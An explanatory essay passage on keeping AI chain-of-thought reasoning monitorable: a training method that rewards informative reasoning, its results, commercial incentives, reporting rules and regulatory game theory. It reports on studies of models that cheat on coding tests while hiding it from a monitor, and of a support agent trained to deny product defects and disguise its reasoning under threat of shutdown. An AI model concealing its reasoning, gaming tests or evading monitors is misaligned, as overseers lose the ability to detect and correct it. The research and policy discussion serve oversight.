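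A language-consistency reward would have missed the problem, because leaving out a sentence about cheating doesn't change the language of the remaining sentences. Readers could conclude less from a chain of thought that didn't mention cheating, even though the run gave no evidence that any word had acquired a new meaning, as "scoreboard" did in o3. Keeping a model's reasoning in English therefore doesn't ensure that people can learn as much from it as they normally would.

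Anthropic also accidentally let its grading system see its models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that if Anthropic uses those models' reasoning to start training later ones, the later models could partly inherit the concealment. o3's vocabulary may have spread the same way, but concealment would be much harder to filter out because there is no odd word to search for.

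Such pressure doesn't always do damage. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that reasoning stayed legible under it in some earlier experiments, and proposes a way to predict the outcome. Until developers can make that prediction reliably, avoiding such pressure is safer.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

A developer could instead reward a model for reasoning that reveals what it is about to do. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested an extra stage of training that does this without asking a monitor for its opinion. The model makes several attempts at a problem *x*. Attempt *i* has a chain of thought *zᵢ* and an output *oᵢ*, and its reward is

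$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)\right]$$

where π is the model's probability, *n* the number of attempts and |*oᵢ*| the length of the output. The first term measures how well the chain predicts its own output. The second measures how well the chains from all the attempts predict that output on average. The average of this reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning tells us about the output beyond what we already know from the problem.

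Suppose a model writes two programs for the same task, each after a chain of thought. The first program is honest and the second cheats on the tests. If the second chain openly plans to cheat, the model might give the cheating program a probability of 0.9 after that chain and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.9/0.5), about 0.59. If both chains are so vague that the probability is 0.5 after either, the reward is zero. Training therefore favours the chain that reveals the plan, even though nobody has labelled either program as cheating.

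Anwar and colleagues gave the most informative quarter of reasoning chains the same capped reward, to keep the model from improving only its clearest reasoning.

A private code could also earn a high reward, because the same model writes the chain and judges how well it predicts the output. An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), showed that mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, since the monitor must also be able to extract the information. The new method therefore limits how far the model's output after a given chain can move from what the original model would have produced after the same chain. If the model starts using "I'll check the tests" to mean "I'll cheat", it will write different programs after those words than the original model would, and training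 penalises the difference.

This limit preserves whatever meanings the words had at the start. If a model already used "Redwood" to mean any safety test, the limit would preserve that usage, much as a KL penalty can preserve a dialect.

### How much readability the training restored

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less useful to a monitor.

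The researchers trained one of the three models, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, to reason briefly. An AI judge rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on how easy it was to follow and on how much of the necessary reasoning it contained, and the researchers combined the two ratings. On graduate-level science questions, the average combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss. It recovered 42% of the loss on a broad set of exam questions and 24% on AIME mathematics problems. These results are more modest than the abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of what the three models lost.

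The exact percentages are also uncertain. An appendix lists the retrained model's score on the science questions as 3.465, slightly below the 3.480 that the main text lists for the model before retraining. The two figures may come from different rounds of judging.

The second was a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while hiding this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The third was another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, playing a customer-support agent. It had been trained on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects, and then on others that described a monitor and the threat of shutdown if the monitor noticed the concealment. The model learned to disguise its reasoning, although none of the documents contained an example of this.

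| | Degraded model | After the new training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating programs that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other programs wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Product defects that the support agent denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less often. To find out why, Anwar and colleagues gave the retrained model's chains of thought to the degraded model and let it write the code. The degraded model produced working programs 47.6% of the time from this reasoning, compared with 12.0% from its own. The new training had therefore mainly taught the model to write reasoning that led to honest solutions it could already produce. When the retrained model did cheat,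 the monitor missed more than 60% of cases.

The limit on changed meanings mattered in the programming test. Without it, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheats but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other programs, and only 20.7% of programs worked.

Making the reasoning readable seems to have reduced accuracy little or not at all. The compressed model's score on AIME problems rose from 58.8% to 64.2%. When Anwar and colleagues applied the method to the original, uncompressed model, its score rose from 77.9% to 80.8% on AIME and fell by less than a point on the science questions. The reasoning became longer, however. The compressed model's median chain grew from 230 to 311 tokens, still less than half the 681 tokens it had used before compression. The uncompressed model's average chain grew from 71 sentences to 115.

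*Monitoring Monitorability* also found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. A developer that pays for every token can save money by shortening the chains, which would discourage this kind of training.

The method hasn't been tested on the kind of drift seen in o3. The three degraded models left out or disguised parts of their reasoning, but none had developed a strange vocabulary. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning. If the gains wore off, a developer would have to repeat the training, and each repetition would start from the meanings that words had for the model by then.

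Others have proposed limiting how much a model can compute without writing. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* suggests teaching a model to stop partway through its layers when the next token is easy to predict. This leaves less room for hidden computation and is roughly the opposite of looping. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* examined reports that the early stages of reinforcement learning can make reasoning more monitorable without targeting it. It found that this depends strongly on the training data, especially on having varied data and examples of following instructions.

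### Commercial reasons to keep reasoning readable

Developers benefit from readable reasoning because it helps them find out why a model failed, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident developers are in their monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions whether anyone, including the developer, would use a system that had become unreliable because the developer could no longer monitor it.

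Customer trust is a weaker incentive to keep reasoning readable. Customers may want an explanation of an answer, but a company can have the model write one separately. When OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning, customers still bought access to the model. Their preferences can even make monitoring harder if a company responds by training the reasoning to sound pleasant, which is how R1 got its friendly style.

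Readable reasoning also benefits people outside the company that maintains it. If it reveals a dangerous tendency early, governments, competitors and the public all gain from the warning. *Astra is hard to monitor* therefore predicts that companies will sacrifice too much readability by default. The result would resemble Farrell and Saloner's excess momentum.

### Reporting duties and the case for laws

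Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report monitorability. Constantin writes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now requires them to report it to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. Signing the code is voluntary, so the requirement applies only to companies that sign.

The Stack quotes OpenAI as disclosing a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability. The disclosure let outsiders debate the change within days, but it didn't stop the release.

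Reports are also hard to compare without an agreed test. OpenAI measures Astra with monitors that see only its reasoning, only its actions, or both, and the three setups give different impressions of how much has been lost. A suitable test may not exist when a model comes out. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, but that nobody noticed at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

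Some writers want the law to require that models' reasoning stay readable. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), published in the law and national security outlet Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that capability shouldn't advance if it makes AI harder for people to scrutinise. They begin with incidents in 2026 in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained access to outside systems. A record of an agent's actions may show that it entered a company's network, but deciding whether this was a mistake or part of a plan often requires some record of its reasoning.

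LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. Requiring them to store chains of thought would be a small change, but it would help investigators only while those chains remain readable.

Pachocki calls for "widely mandated safety bars", enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Dean Ball, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, compares the dispute over Astra's architecture to arguing on social media about a company's finances when no one has audited its accounts. He wants a law that gives independent experts access to such design decisions and lets them report candidly to the government and the public. An audit could resolve a factual dispute like the one over Astra's depth, but someone would still have to decide how much depth is acceptable.

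### The competition problem

A developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable may lose to one that doesn't. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, warned that even if OpenAI goes no further with architectures like Astra's, "others might" (Fortune, 2026). He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

Suppose two developers each earn 10 while both keep their models' reasoning readable. If only one drops readability to make its model better or cheaper, it earns 12 and the other earns 6. If both drop it, each earns 7, because neither has an advantage and both have lost a useful tool. Whatever the other does, each developer earns more by dropping readability (12 instead of 10, or 7 instead of 6), so both drop it and earn 7 instead of 10.

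A shared rule can prevent this if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the 2 that a developer would gain. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 8. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, also quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, argues that all developers should want shared limits, since none benefits from very capable models whose harmful behaviour nobody can detect. A rule in one country would deter only the developers it covers, so rivals elsewhere would keep their advantage.

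The problem would be milder if Carroll and others are right that unmonitored models soon become a liability to their owners. If being the only one to drop readability brought in only 9, each developer would keep its reasoning readable as long as the other did, and an announcement might be enough to keep both doing so. Nobody outside the companies knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth. The answer also depends on how much performance a less readable design adds.

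These payoffs differ from those of a locked-in standard. A railway that changed its gauge alone lost traffic, so the old gauge persisted without a law. Sweden used a mandate to switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, but after the switch any driver who went back to the left risked a collision, so the new rule needed little enforcement. A readability mandate would protect an existing standard that each company might gain by abandoning. It would need continual inspection, and companies would be more tempted to break it as the alternatives improved.

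A closer comparison is a 1299 rule of the Florentine money changers' guild, which forbade members to keep their account books in the new Arabic numerals and required them to write amounts out in letters. Historians often attribute the rule to fear of fraud, because a dishonest clerk could easily turn a 0 into a 6 or a 9. The rule kept an older notation for the sake of people who had to check the books, but it applied only to the finished ledger, so merchants could still calculate in numerals. A rule for language models would have to cover the reasoning itself, which is harder to inspect and is where a better notation helps most.

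It is also hard to decide what such a rule should measure. Inspectors could check a cap on opaque serial depth from a model's design, but the cap would have no effect on drift. They could also easily check for English words, but the model in Google's accident might have passed that test. A requirement that monitors catch a certain share of bad behaviour comes closer to what people want, but it would give developers a reason to train their models to do well on the official test.

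Mandates can also preserve a standard after something better has appeared. If researchers learn to read a network's internal numbers reliably, a rule that still required written reasoning would be a burden with little benefit. OpenAI allows for this in its own commitment, which is to accept no further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It hasn't said what the limit is, so other companies can't yet match it and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has reached it.
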